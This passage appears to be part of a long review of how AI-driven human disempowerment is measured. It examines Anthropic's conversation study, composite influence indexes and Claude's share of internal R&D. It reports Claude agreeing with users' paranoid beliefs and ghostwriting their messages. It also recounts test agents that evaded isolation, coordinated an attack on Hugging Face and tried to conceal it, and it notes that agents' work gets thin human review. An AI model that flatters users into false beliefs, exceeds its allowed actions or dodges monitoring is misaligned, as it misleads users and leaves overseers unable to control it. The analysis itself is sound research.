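The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5 percent. The rate was roughly 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

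Users had mostly asked for the responses they received. When Claude distorted a user's view of reality, it usually did so by enthusiastically agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by making things up. It sent replies such as "CONFIRMED" to some users who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Other users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them.

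### How the conversations became numbers

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little bearing on the subject, such as technical help, or in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or 7.35 percent of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also looked for signs of "actualized" disempowerment, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. Opus then described the behavior in each conversation, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group. Nobody at Anthropic read the conversations themselves, which protected users' privacy.

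To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. But one level may separate a moderate case from a severe one. A second human rater would have helped, since two careful people could disagree about whether an assistant had endorsed a questionable belief or just been polite about it.

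In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step removed about 12 percent of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for potential. It therefore probably removed some relevant conversations from the December sample too.

### How false alarms could produce much of the headline rate

Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. When something is this rare, mistakes about ordinary conversations can outnumber the genuine cases. The number of conversations that Opus flags is

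$$R = sT + f(N - T)$$

where $N$ is the number it rated, $T$ is the number of genuine severe cases among them, $s$ is the share of genuine cases it catches, and $f$ is the share of the others that it wrongly rates as severe. Here $R$ is about 1,140 and $N$ is 110,233. If Opus catches every genuine case, the results for different values of $f$ are:

| Other conversations wrongly rated severe | False alarms | Genuine cases | Genuine cases as a share of the full sample |
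|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110 | 1,030 | 0.069% |
| 0.5% | 550 | 590 | 0.039% |
| 1% | 1,100 | 40 | 0.003% |

A classifier that was right about 99 percent of ordinary conversations could therefore produce almost the whole reported rate through false alarms. The validation cannot rule this out, because only 50 of the human ratings concerned reality distortion. Even if none of them had exposed a false alarm, a false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent would still be statistically possible. Those 50 conversations also came from a different source and included extra cases that seemed severe, so they do not show how Opus performs on typical traffic.

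Opus could also have missed genuine cases. If it caught 80 percent of them and $f$ was 0.1 percent, the true rate would be about 0.086 percent, higher than the reported rate even before adding the cases lost in screening. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

For authority projection, the rarest amplifying factor, Opus was supposed to find users who treated the AI as their superior. The second most common pattern it found was the reverse, in which users made the AI call them "Master", and this is direct evidence of false alarms. The summaries of severe reality distortion are more reassuring because they describe the same recognizable patterns of paranoia and grandiosity across many conversations, which random errors would not produce.

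A likelier mistake is rating a moderate case as severe. Opus rated about 6,000 conversations as moderate for reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly rated another 600 moderate conversations as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe cases. The behavior in them might still be worrying, but it would not match the headline's description.

Researchers could settle much of this by reading a few hundred of the flagged conversations and counting how many deserved the rating. Privacy rules prevented that for the December sample. But users who click Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button share the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so checking those conversations seems feasible.

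The figures for actualized disempowerment are even less certain. Opus flagged actualized reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018 percent, or about 720 and 270 conversations. If it checked for each only in conversations where it had already found potential for the same kind of distortion, the 270 cases came from about 13,200 conversations, and a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent could account for all of them. Sharma and colleagues tested these classifiers on only a handful of known examples.

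The researchers think their estimates of actualized disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but the estimates may also include false cases, and nobody has measured either error well enough to know which is larger.

### Why potential is different from harm

Sharma and colleagues compare potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and knows far more about it. That position could easily harm the patient, but it usually doesn't, because doctors are trained and expected to act in the patient's interest. Similarly, an assistant may reach the moral judgment that the user would have reached with more time. If a woman says her partner hit her and Claude tells her to leave, the study could count this as a definitive verdict on someone else's relationship, even though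 the advice might be accurate, welcome and consistent with her values.

The percentages are also shares of conversations, not people. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random at the reported rate, someone who had 50 conversations in a month would have about a 3.7 percent chance of encountering it at least once. If it kept recurring with the same few users, far fewer people would encounter it, but each might be in serious trouble. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

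The same caution applies to the estimate that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The estimate holds only if the rate carries over to that chatbot, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies because their models and users differ.

### The trend and the approval ratings

Because Anthropic keeps most Claude conversations for only a limited period, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 but continued gradually over several months, which suggests that the new models were not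 the only cause.

They may not have been a cause, because a change in who gives feedback could produce the same trend. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 40 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models halve the complaints, the total falls to 800 and the potentially disempowering share rises from 4 to 5 percent, though there are still only 40 such conversations. The share also rose within high-risk topics, so a shift from coding to personal matters cannot explain the whole increase. But complaints could have fallen within those topics too, or users could have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

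An appendix reports that months in which mental health was a more popular topic also had more potentially disempowering conversations about it, with a correlation of 0.92. This adds little evidence about cause, because the data cover only about fourteen months and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will be strongly correlated.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. This does not mean that users prefer to be disempowered. The rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have been pleased just to get a finished letter to a difficult relative, and nobody knows how users would have rated a more careful answer.

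Approval was below average for actualized action distortion, but this is almost true by definition, since a user expressing regret is one of its main signs. Approval was also lower for actualized value judgment distortion, though that result is uncertain because Sharma and colleagues had found no confirmed example to test the classifier on. Users with signs of actualized reality distortion still approved more often than average, perhaps because they did not know that their new beliefs were false.

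The approval ratings raise the worry that training AI to please users will make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to favor them. Developers use these scores in training. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones. This suggests that ordinary training would not push strongly towards disempowerment, but would not do much to prevent it either. The test is one of the better ones in this literature because it could have confirmed the worry.

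### From one person to society

In records of conversations with Claude, a chat with a member of parliament has the same weight as a chat with a teenager. If the politician uses Claude to draft a speech, the record shows that one person asked for help with writing. It does not show whether anyone listened, how other members voted, or whether constituents could have persuaded the politician to say something else. More conversations would make estimates for individual users more precise but would not add this information.

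Sharma and colleagues describe one way the disempowerment of individuals could affect society. Teams of humans and AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the humans in those teams were disempowered. The researchers expect people to compete with such teams before competing directly with independent AI systems.

The study did not observe any step of this argument happening. It measured the potential for distortion, mostly in private life, whereas the argument concerns teams that compete in the economy. Rates of potential distortion were very low for software development and much lower for business than for relationships. The most important unmeasured step is the claim that human–AI teams produce work that differs systematically in its values from the work of people without AI.

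The word "systematically" is essential. If one user decides that his neighbor is a spy and another decides that she is a prophet, both may be in trouble, but their errors do not move society in a common direction. An assistant's bias could do so if it affects many users in the same way. For example, one model's edits made human-written posts more favorable to most of the political positions tested. To measure this in a workplace, researchers could ask hospital managers how they want to balance patients' rest against family visits, have some write a visiting policy alone and others with an assistant, and then compare each policy with its writer's stated priorities. A separate test could show whether hospitals prefer the assisted policies.

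Situational disempowerment is also only one of several routes to gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of it. The translator who lost her clients to software may see her situation accurately and act on her own values, in which case she would not count as situationally disempowered. No rate of situational disempowerment in chats, even zero, would therefore confirm or refute the 2025 paper.

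### Follow-ups and outside access

ICML listed *Who's in Charge?* as a poster in 2026, and the prompts used for its ratings are public. Another AI company could run the same procedure on its own conversations, but outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to repeat it on Anthropic's. A replication by another company would show how much the results depend on Claude, since Claude models both took part in the original conversations and rated them.

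*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares an existing course on using AI with the study's categories of disempowerment to see which problems the lessons might prevent. The match is strongest for the three kinds of distortion and weaker for the amplifying factors, because the course deals more with what people do wrong with AI than with how they relate to it emotionally. The author made the comparison after reading the study and warns that it could be a rationalization. The paper shows that the categories are useful to a teacher, but it does not build on the study's data, so an error in the reported rates would not affect that result.

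Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to an independent check. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, however, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it. Because people often stay in charge when they delegate important work, the amount of delegation is a poor measure of how much influence they have lost.

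The pilot addressed different questions from those in *Who's in Charge?* and used the same company's data, so it is not a replication. It also had the same difficulty with classification. The outside researchers never saw the conversations, so they had to test their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

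### Agents acting together

In these chats, many people each deal with one AI system. A record of many AI systems dealing with one another became public in August 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems had gone outside their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did so with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

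Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. The agents divided the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments, parts of which the recipients passed on to others. They developed conventions for claiming or halting a task. Some risked their own test results by running experiments to gain information for the rest, and the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

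The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The rough number of agents is probably more reliable than any account of why they cooperated. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so the cooperation may not have been spontaneous.

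In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall of Anthropic was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts above individual goals, and David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called them a "mini-society". The comparison is reasonable with respect to the division of labor. But many of the agents were trying to pass the same impossible test, whereas much of politics exists because people want different things. So the incident offers little evidence about how AI systems would behave if they served rival companies or quarreling neighbors.

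In ARCHES's terms, the incident was closer to single/multi than to multi/multi delegation because one organization was running many agents. Hugging Face had delegated nothing but was still harmed, much like the bystander in the grid experiments. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organize themselves in ways their operator did not intend, which matters for keeping a society of humans and AI systems under human control. It is weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment because the agents acted within days and did not replace anyone in an institution.

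The evidence came from an incident review, not from a civilizational-alignment project. OpenAI needed to know what its agents had done, and Wijk and colleagues examined the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The reviewers would have had reason to ask the same questions even if nobody had written ARCHES or the 2025 paper.

The review contains a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. People commissioned it, chose its questions and signed its conclusions, but they could not have read everything themselves in the time available. They noticed no lies from GPT-5.6 Sol, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

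## Indicators of human influence across society

An incident review covers a few days at one company. To find out whether people are losing influence across whole societies, researchers would have to measure that influence repeatedly for years, as statistical offices measure prices and unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues proposed such measures for the economy, culture and politics in a 2025 paper, and suggested that researchers develop others for science and education.

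### What the 2025 paper proposed

For the economy, they proposed going beyond labor's share of GDP by also tracking AI's share, separate from labor and capital. Their other proposed measures were the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.

Their cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are. They also proposed testing whether AI can sway people's emotions or invent new ideologies. In politics, they proposed tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. Their other political measures are AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how far democratic procedures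 still affect outcomes.

The paper does not define a "major" decision or explain how to tell who "primarily" made it, so someone still has to turn each proposal into a measure. Some related figures exist. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, compares what experts expect in 2030 with current levels. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* includes an estimate of how much public code comes from one AI tool. Anthropic has begun to rate how much of its own research and development Claude leads, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

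The table matches these figures to the proposals. It does not cover all official statistics, so a published series may exist even where the entry is "none given".

| Proposed measure | Related figure | Source | What the figure measures, or what a series would have to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of GDP | About 60% in the United States for over a century | Kulveit and colleagues | Pay for work, whatever causes it to change |
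| AI's share of GDP | About 1% of US electricity in 2025 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Physical resources that AI uses |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | Mint | Who carries out tasks at one company |
| Unsupervised AI spending | None given | | Purchases that AI systems complete without a person's approval |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by AI | 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub in 2026 | The Next Web | Output of one AI tool, whether or not anyone uses it |
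| Relationships between people and AI | About 6% of adults with daily AI companionship in 2025 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | How common the relationships are, but not how deep |
| Complexity of legislation | None given | | Length, cross-references or readers' understanding of a law |
| AI in law and policymaking | None given | | Who proposes, drafts and rejects the options |

The figures for electricity and companionship are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the panel's median forecasts for 2030 by the growth the panel says they imply. The forecasts are 7 percent of US electricity, which implies about sevenfold growth, and 15 percent of adults, which implies about two-and-a-half-fold growth.

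### Statistics borrowed from elsewhere

Nobody collected these figures to track human influence, and most of them can change for unrelated reasons. The great advantage of labor's share of GDP is its long historical record, but the share could fall because rents rose or unions weakened, with no contribution from AI.

GDP and household income could also be misleading. Both could rise throughout the "relative" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stay wealthy but direct less and less of the economy. In the harsher "absolute" version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Statistical offices could detect that with data they already have, such as the share of household income spent on food, housing and fuel. But the warning would come late, because people would probably have lost much of their influence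 before necessities became unaffordable.

AI's share of GDP is hard even to define. National accounts divide income between workers and owners of capital, and an AI system is neither. If an insurer replaces half its claims staff with software, the savings appear as profit for the insurer or revenue for the software company. Accountants would have to decide how much of that profit came from the software and how much from the insurer's brand, offices and remaining staff. AI's electricity use avoids this problem, but it would fall if chips became more efficient, even while AI took over more work.

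A share of output depends heavily on which total is used. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes 2.6 million public commits (recorded changes to a project) a week on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. These are 4.5 percent of public commits, but less than 1 percent of the 275 million commits GitHub processes each week, a total that may include private projects. Neither percentage includes code that people copied from other AI tools. They also don't measure consumption, which was part of the original proposal, because a song that a billion people hear matters more to a culture than a million songs that nobody plays.

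Adoption statistics have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how much people still decide. The expert panel's median forecast is that AI will assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. That total would count both a surgeon who checks an AI summary against the scans and a clerk who pastes in an AI answer unread. The Metaculus question *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) is about the share who will call it "mature" in 2029. A company could use AI in every department while people still make all its important decisions, or it could use AI only once a year but let it choose which factories to close.

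Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI data, warns that the data infrastructure needed to track AI's impact is struggling to keep up with AI. Better infrastructure would improve counts of who uses AI and how often, but researchers would still have to work out which kinds of use reduce people's influence.

### Augmentation and displacement

Anthropic's Economic Index addresses part of that problem by recording how people divide work with Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which Claude does the task directly, from augmentation, in which a person and Claude work on it together. In the first edition, from February 2025, augmentation made up 57 percent and automation 43 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By September 2025, Anthropic put automation at about 50 percent in the Claude app and 77 percent among businesses that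 connect Claude to their own software. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of use in the app.

These figures show no clear trend in the app, and combining them with business figures could create a misleading one. Suppose automation stays at 50 percent in the app and 77 percent among businesses. If businesses grow from 20 to 60 percent of all use, total automation rises from about 55 to 66 percent, even though neither group has changed how it uses Claude.

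The categories are also only loosely connected to influence. A charity director who has Claude send 500 receipts has automated a task and lost nothing she cares about. If she then spends an hour discussing with Claude which programs to close and adopts criteria it suggested, that counts as augmentation, but this is where she might have given up some influence. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the difference between delegating fully and working back and forth was subtle.

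David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, saying that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He had suggested falling rates of sexually transmitted disease as a possible sign of disempowerment, since isolated people who live in virtual reality would have fewer partners. But better medicine could also lower the rates.

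One option is to measure the parts of influence separately. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk by Alex Tamkin, describes human agency as people's ability to control, intervene and make informed decisions about the direction of the world around them. In the charity director's case, an observer could check whether she can change the criteria, can halt a closure once it has begun, and knows what the criteria leave out.

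Anthropic (2026) moved a little in this direction in its January report, which added measures of how much autonomy users give Claude and of skill, task complexity, success and purpose. Anthropic produces these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts. Autonomy is closer to control than the split between automation and augmentation. But someone who gives Claude a lot of autonomy may be able to take it back the next day, so an indicator of lasting disempowerment would have to include how difficult that is. An office could estimate this difficulty by working without AI for a few days each year and recording how far it fell behind.

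### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Indexes designed specifically to track human influence have made less progress. Duvenaud described a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index in the same interview, which Wiblin recorded on 21 August 2025. He said that Jan Kulveit and Deger Turan, two of his co-authors on the 2025 paper, were behind it and that he was not doing much of the work himself. Turan is chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

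The indicators are meant to turn claims about lost human influence into questions concrete enough for experts and experienced forecasters to assign probabilities to. Duvenaud complained that people who disagree with the argument currently have to write their own paper or appear on a podcast. In early July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence by 2030, and threats to US democracy. The Gradual Disempowerment Index was not among them, and no values for it seem to have been published.

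The democracy index shows how such an indicator might work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, it combines forecasts on many questions, including whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Forecasters put that at 3.5 percent. The index rises when such probabilities rise. Readers can see every question, and using many forecasters limits the influence of any one biased expert.

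An index like this would supply the dated predictions that the gradual disempowerment argument lacks, because each question eventually has an answer. The index value itself would be weaker evidence because it would measure what forecasters expect, which could rise after an alarming news story even if nobody had lost any influence.

The questions also need enough forecasters. The 75.4 percent estimate for Metaculus' question about business leaders looks precise, but it came from just three people. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a much more relevant question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* The Forecasting Research Institute developed it in a study of what experts consider most informative about catastrophic AI risk. The market gave it a 34 percent chance, but with so little trading that the estimate is almost meaningless.

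An index can also change only because its questions did. Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions in the democracy index, while Metaculus listed 40 in July 2026. If the organizers add or drop questions, they need to recalculate earlier values with the same questions as later ones.

### An index of power between groups

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a different composite at the 2025 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They want to track how power shifts between four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For any two groups, A and B, they describe A's power over B in six parts:

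- bases: the resources A can draw on, such as data or money
- means: the ways A can use them, such as passing a law
- scope: the parts of B's behavior that A can affect
- degree: how far A changes the probability of each action by B
- cost to A of exerting influence
- cost to B of complying

Four groups form twelve ordered pairs, so the index already needs 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version might split the technology sector into ten separate actors, which would raise the number to 936. They also warn that the parts of the index may not be comparable. One group might have more money while another has better legal means, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

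The paper concentrates on theory and publishes no numerical values. It follows an international handbook that lists ten steps for building a composite index, and covers the first. For the rest, it recommends the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because a technology executive's status might otherwise sway a representative of a community group.

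Even a finished index would not measure gradual disempowerment directly. Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among *human* actors, so by their definition an AI system cannot hold any. If a ministry and a software company both let AI systems make all their decisions, the balance of power could look unchanged. The index would be better suited to detecting a concentration of power in a few companies, which is also a serious problem but could happen while people still made all the decisions.

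### Tracking who sits in decisive coalitions

RAND's proposal counts AI systems as participants. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They recommend that organizations and governments track the human share of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. They also want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as one dimension of AI risk.

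Counting members avoids the problem of comparing money with legal power, but the problem returns when someone wants a national figure. A country has thousands of school boards and one central bank, so a simple average would almost entirely reflect school boards. The metrics are therefore most useful for tracking one institution at a time.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, takes the simpler approach of gathering indicators and news about AI's role in important functions of society. It cites gradual disempowerment as its reason for existing, so it clearly descends from the 2025 paper. Readers can judge each indicator for themselves, but they have no single number to follow.

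### Weights, baselines and gaming

A single number requires weights, and weights can decide whether influence appears to rise or fall. Suppose researchers score human influence over three areas from 0 to 100, and obtain these results in two successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 80 | 60 |
| Culture | 60 | 70 |
| Politics | 70 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 70 | 68.3 |
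| Average with 20% on the economy and 40% on each of the others | 68 | 70 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 60 | 60 |

Depending on the weights in a composite score, the same data can show a decline, an improvement or no change. In an average, a gain in culture also offsets a loss in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area tend to cause losses in the others, so they call for separate work on interactions, such as AI's part in lobbying, where economic power turns into political power. Anyone who publishes a composite should therefore include the separate scores and state whether the result holds under other reasonable weights.

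An index also needs a baseline. A 2027 score of 60 for human influence over politics would be worrying if the 1990 score was 80, but encouraging if it was 40. Researchers can sometimes construct a baseline after the fact. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) introduced a global index that runs from 1900 to 2012. The index came from Varieties of Democracy, a project with about 2,500 country experts. Researchers could ask similar experts how closely, say, Danish housing policy followed public opinion in 1990. But the experts would need to use a lot of judgment to answer, and few groups could afford 2,500 of them.

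Once money or power depends on an indicator, people have reason to manipulate it, and Duvenaud expects this to happen to most of the measures that matter. One of his examples is whether humans receive more than 10 percent of GDP. In a future with many mixtures of human and AI, he says, some of them would claim to be human. If that claim were accepted, the measure could stay above 10 percent while people as we now know them received almost nothing. He also allows that some of these successors might deserve their share, in which case the dispute over who counts as human would be partly about ethics.

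RAND's minimum human presence could fail much sooner. A hospital required to keep three humans on a five-member committee could appoint three who approved everything the AI members proposed. The hospital would comply fully, and the human share of its coalitions would stay the same. Inspectors would need a second measure that is harder to fake along with the first, such as how often the human members change or reject a proposal and can explain why.

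### How Anthropic scores Claude's share of its research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, released in September 2026, is a useful test case because it covers whole areas of work inside an institution and has values at two dates. By Anthropic's account, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint describes the top three levels:

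- AL3: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic calls this "leads".
- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution.

None of the measured work reached AL5, while over 90 percent was at AL3 or above.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then researched how Anthropic carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

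Much of the jump from under 1 to 26 percent could reflect small changes around one threshold. If all the work had been at AL3 in February and 26 percent had moved up to AL4 by August, the headline figure would have risen from 0 to 26 percent, but the average level only from 3 to 3.26. That would still be a fast change for six months, but a much less dramatic one than the headline figure suggests.

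The July task list may also affect the comparison. Economists face the same problem with price indexes, because a basket of goods chosen today contains products that people hardly bought a few years ago. If Anthropic applied the July list to February, the comparison would leave out work that people did in February but had abandoned by July. It could also include tasks that exist only because Claude made them easy. Calculating the change with both an old list and a new one would show how much the choice of list affects the result.

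Because Claude does both the research and the rating, the same mistakes could affect both steps. For example, Claude might accept an engineer's casual message that "Claude did it" in both steps when the engineer had rewritten half the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

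Surveying staff would not necessarily be better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the evaluators' earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. Outside auditors could instead choose 100 of the 378 detailed categories at random and examine the original work. If the categories counted equally, this would estimate the share to within about 7 or 8 percentage points, enough to distinguish 26 percent from 10 percent.

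### Execution, decisions and supervision

The index comes closer to measuring who makes decisions than a count of AI-written text does. The Next Web reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code. The company could claim that AI does 80 percent of its work if it counted written code, 26 percent if it counted tasks that Claude leads, or 0 percent if it counted tasks without human involvement.

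But even "leads" mostly describes who carries out a task. At AL4, a person still writes the high-level prompt. If a researcher decides to study a new training method and Claude runs the whole study, the researcher made the most important choice. The study could get the same rating on the index if Claude had suggested it and the researcher had just agreed. To measure influence, the raters would need to record who chose the goal.

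They would also need to record what supervision involved. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these a week reached a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people reviewed roughly one in every 1 to 2 million through this channel.

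People still look at some of the rest, because engineers also see the work of agents they run themselves. But according to The Next Web, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. As each reviewer's workload grows, "a human supervises" could come to mean a quick glance without changing the share of work at AL4. A more useful indicator would be the share of AI-led work that a person examined closely enough to be able to object.

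### A version for a bank or a ministry

Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish figures comparable to its own. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies to learn how much AI speeds up AI development, because public benchmarks cannot show it. The same reasoning applies to a bank or a government ministry, whose decisions affect more people directly.

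A bank could start with its lending records to measure human influence, but counting tasks would give a poor result. For example, a bank might make 9,500 consumer loans of $5,000 and 500 business loans of $400,000 each month, with AI leading the decision on 90 percent of the consumer loans and 5 percent of the business loans. AI would then lead 86 percent of lending by number of loans but 21 percent by value. Both figures are correct, but neither includes the decision to stop lending in a poor district, which might affect more people than any loan.

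The bank would therefore need to list its main kinds of decisions and say in advance how much each one counts. For a sample of each kind, raters would record who proposed the options, who chose between them and who could have reversed the choice. The raters should not work for the bank or rely only on the AI model it uses. A banking supervisor could do this during its existing inspections. Banks also used automated credit scoring long before language models, so old loan files could provide a baseline that most institutions lack.

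In a ministry, a minister or official signs every important decision, so a record of signatures would show complete human control regardless of how each decision was reached. The raters would have to trace each policy through its drafts. They might find that officials considered six ways to reform housing benefit, five of them drafted by an AI system, and that the minister chose the sixth after officials rewrote it. In another case, the minister might have chosen between two options that AI wrote and nobody changed.

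Confidentiality would prevent the ministry from publishing most of this material, but a national audit office could inspect the drafts and publish only the totals. The ministry would first have to save each draft with a note of who or what wrote it. This takes little effort if officials do it at the time, but an auditor ten years later might be unable to tell which options came from people.

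## Workshops and funding calls

Measurements like these would need money, and researchers from several disciplines would have to agree on what to measure. Since July 2025, researchers who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment have organized a series of workshops on life after AGI, and funders have offered millions of dollars for related research. Meetings and grants show what people intend to do and how much work they could do, but not whether they have found anything. A project that began at one of these meetings could easily take a year or two to be published.

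### Thirteen talks in Vancouver

The Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop took place on 14 July 2025 in Vancouver, alongside ICML. Its organizers were David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, four of the 2025 paper's six authors. They wanted to know what roles people could have once AI surpasses human abilities, and which good arrangements of society, if any, would be stable.

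The workshop announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists empirical questions as the focus of discussion. One is whether aligning single AI systems with single humans could be enough to solve global coordination problems, which is close to the question that led Critch and Krueger to look beyond single/single delegation. Another is what evidence could show which trajectory the world is on.

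Few of the talks presented such evidence. The table sorts all the talks using the descriptions in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. A talk counts as data if the speaker reported new observations of people, AI systems or historical records. It counts as a formal model if the speaker derived a conclusion from defined players, payoffs or equations. Every other talk counts as conceptual, even if the speaker recommended collecting data. The times are recording lengths.

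| Speaker | Minutes | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 29 | Whether good values can survive competition | Conceptual |
| Ngo | 23 | Healthy relations between very unequal beings | Conceptual |
| MacInnes | 13 | How competition can make states treat citizens worse | Conceptual (borderline) |
| Khurana | 8 | What corporations can teach about alignment | Conceptual |
| Barez | 7 | Which AI capabilities strengthen states or citizens | Conceptual |
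| Casper | 7 | Dangers of highly capable open-weight models | Conceptual (borderline) |
| Qiu | 7 | Feedback loops between AI output and human culture | Data |
| Lowe | 6 | Aligning institutions along with AI | Conceptual |
| Patell | 6 | Whether competing states can maintain welfare | Formal model |
| Steinhardt | 6 | How future AI systems will shape their own development | Conceptual |
| Erkers | 5 | Two scenarios for the near future | Conceptual |
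| Ovadya | 5 | Upgrading democratic institutions | Conceptual |
| Yelizarova | 5 | Where wealth might become concentrated | Conceptual (borderline) |

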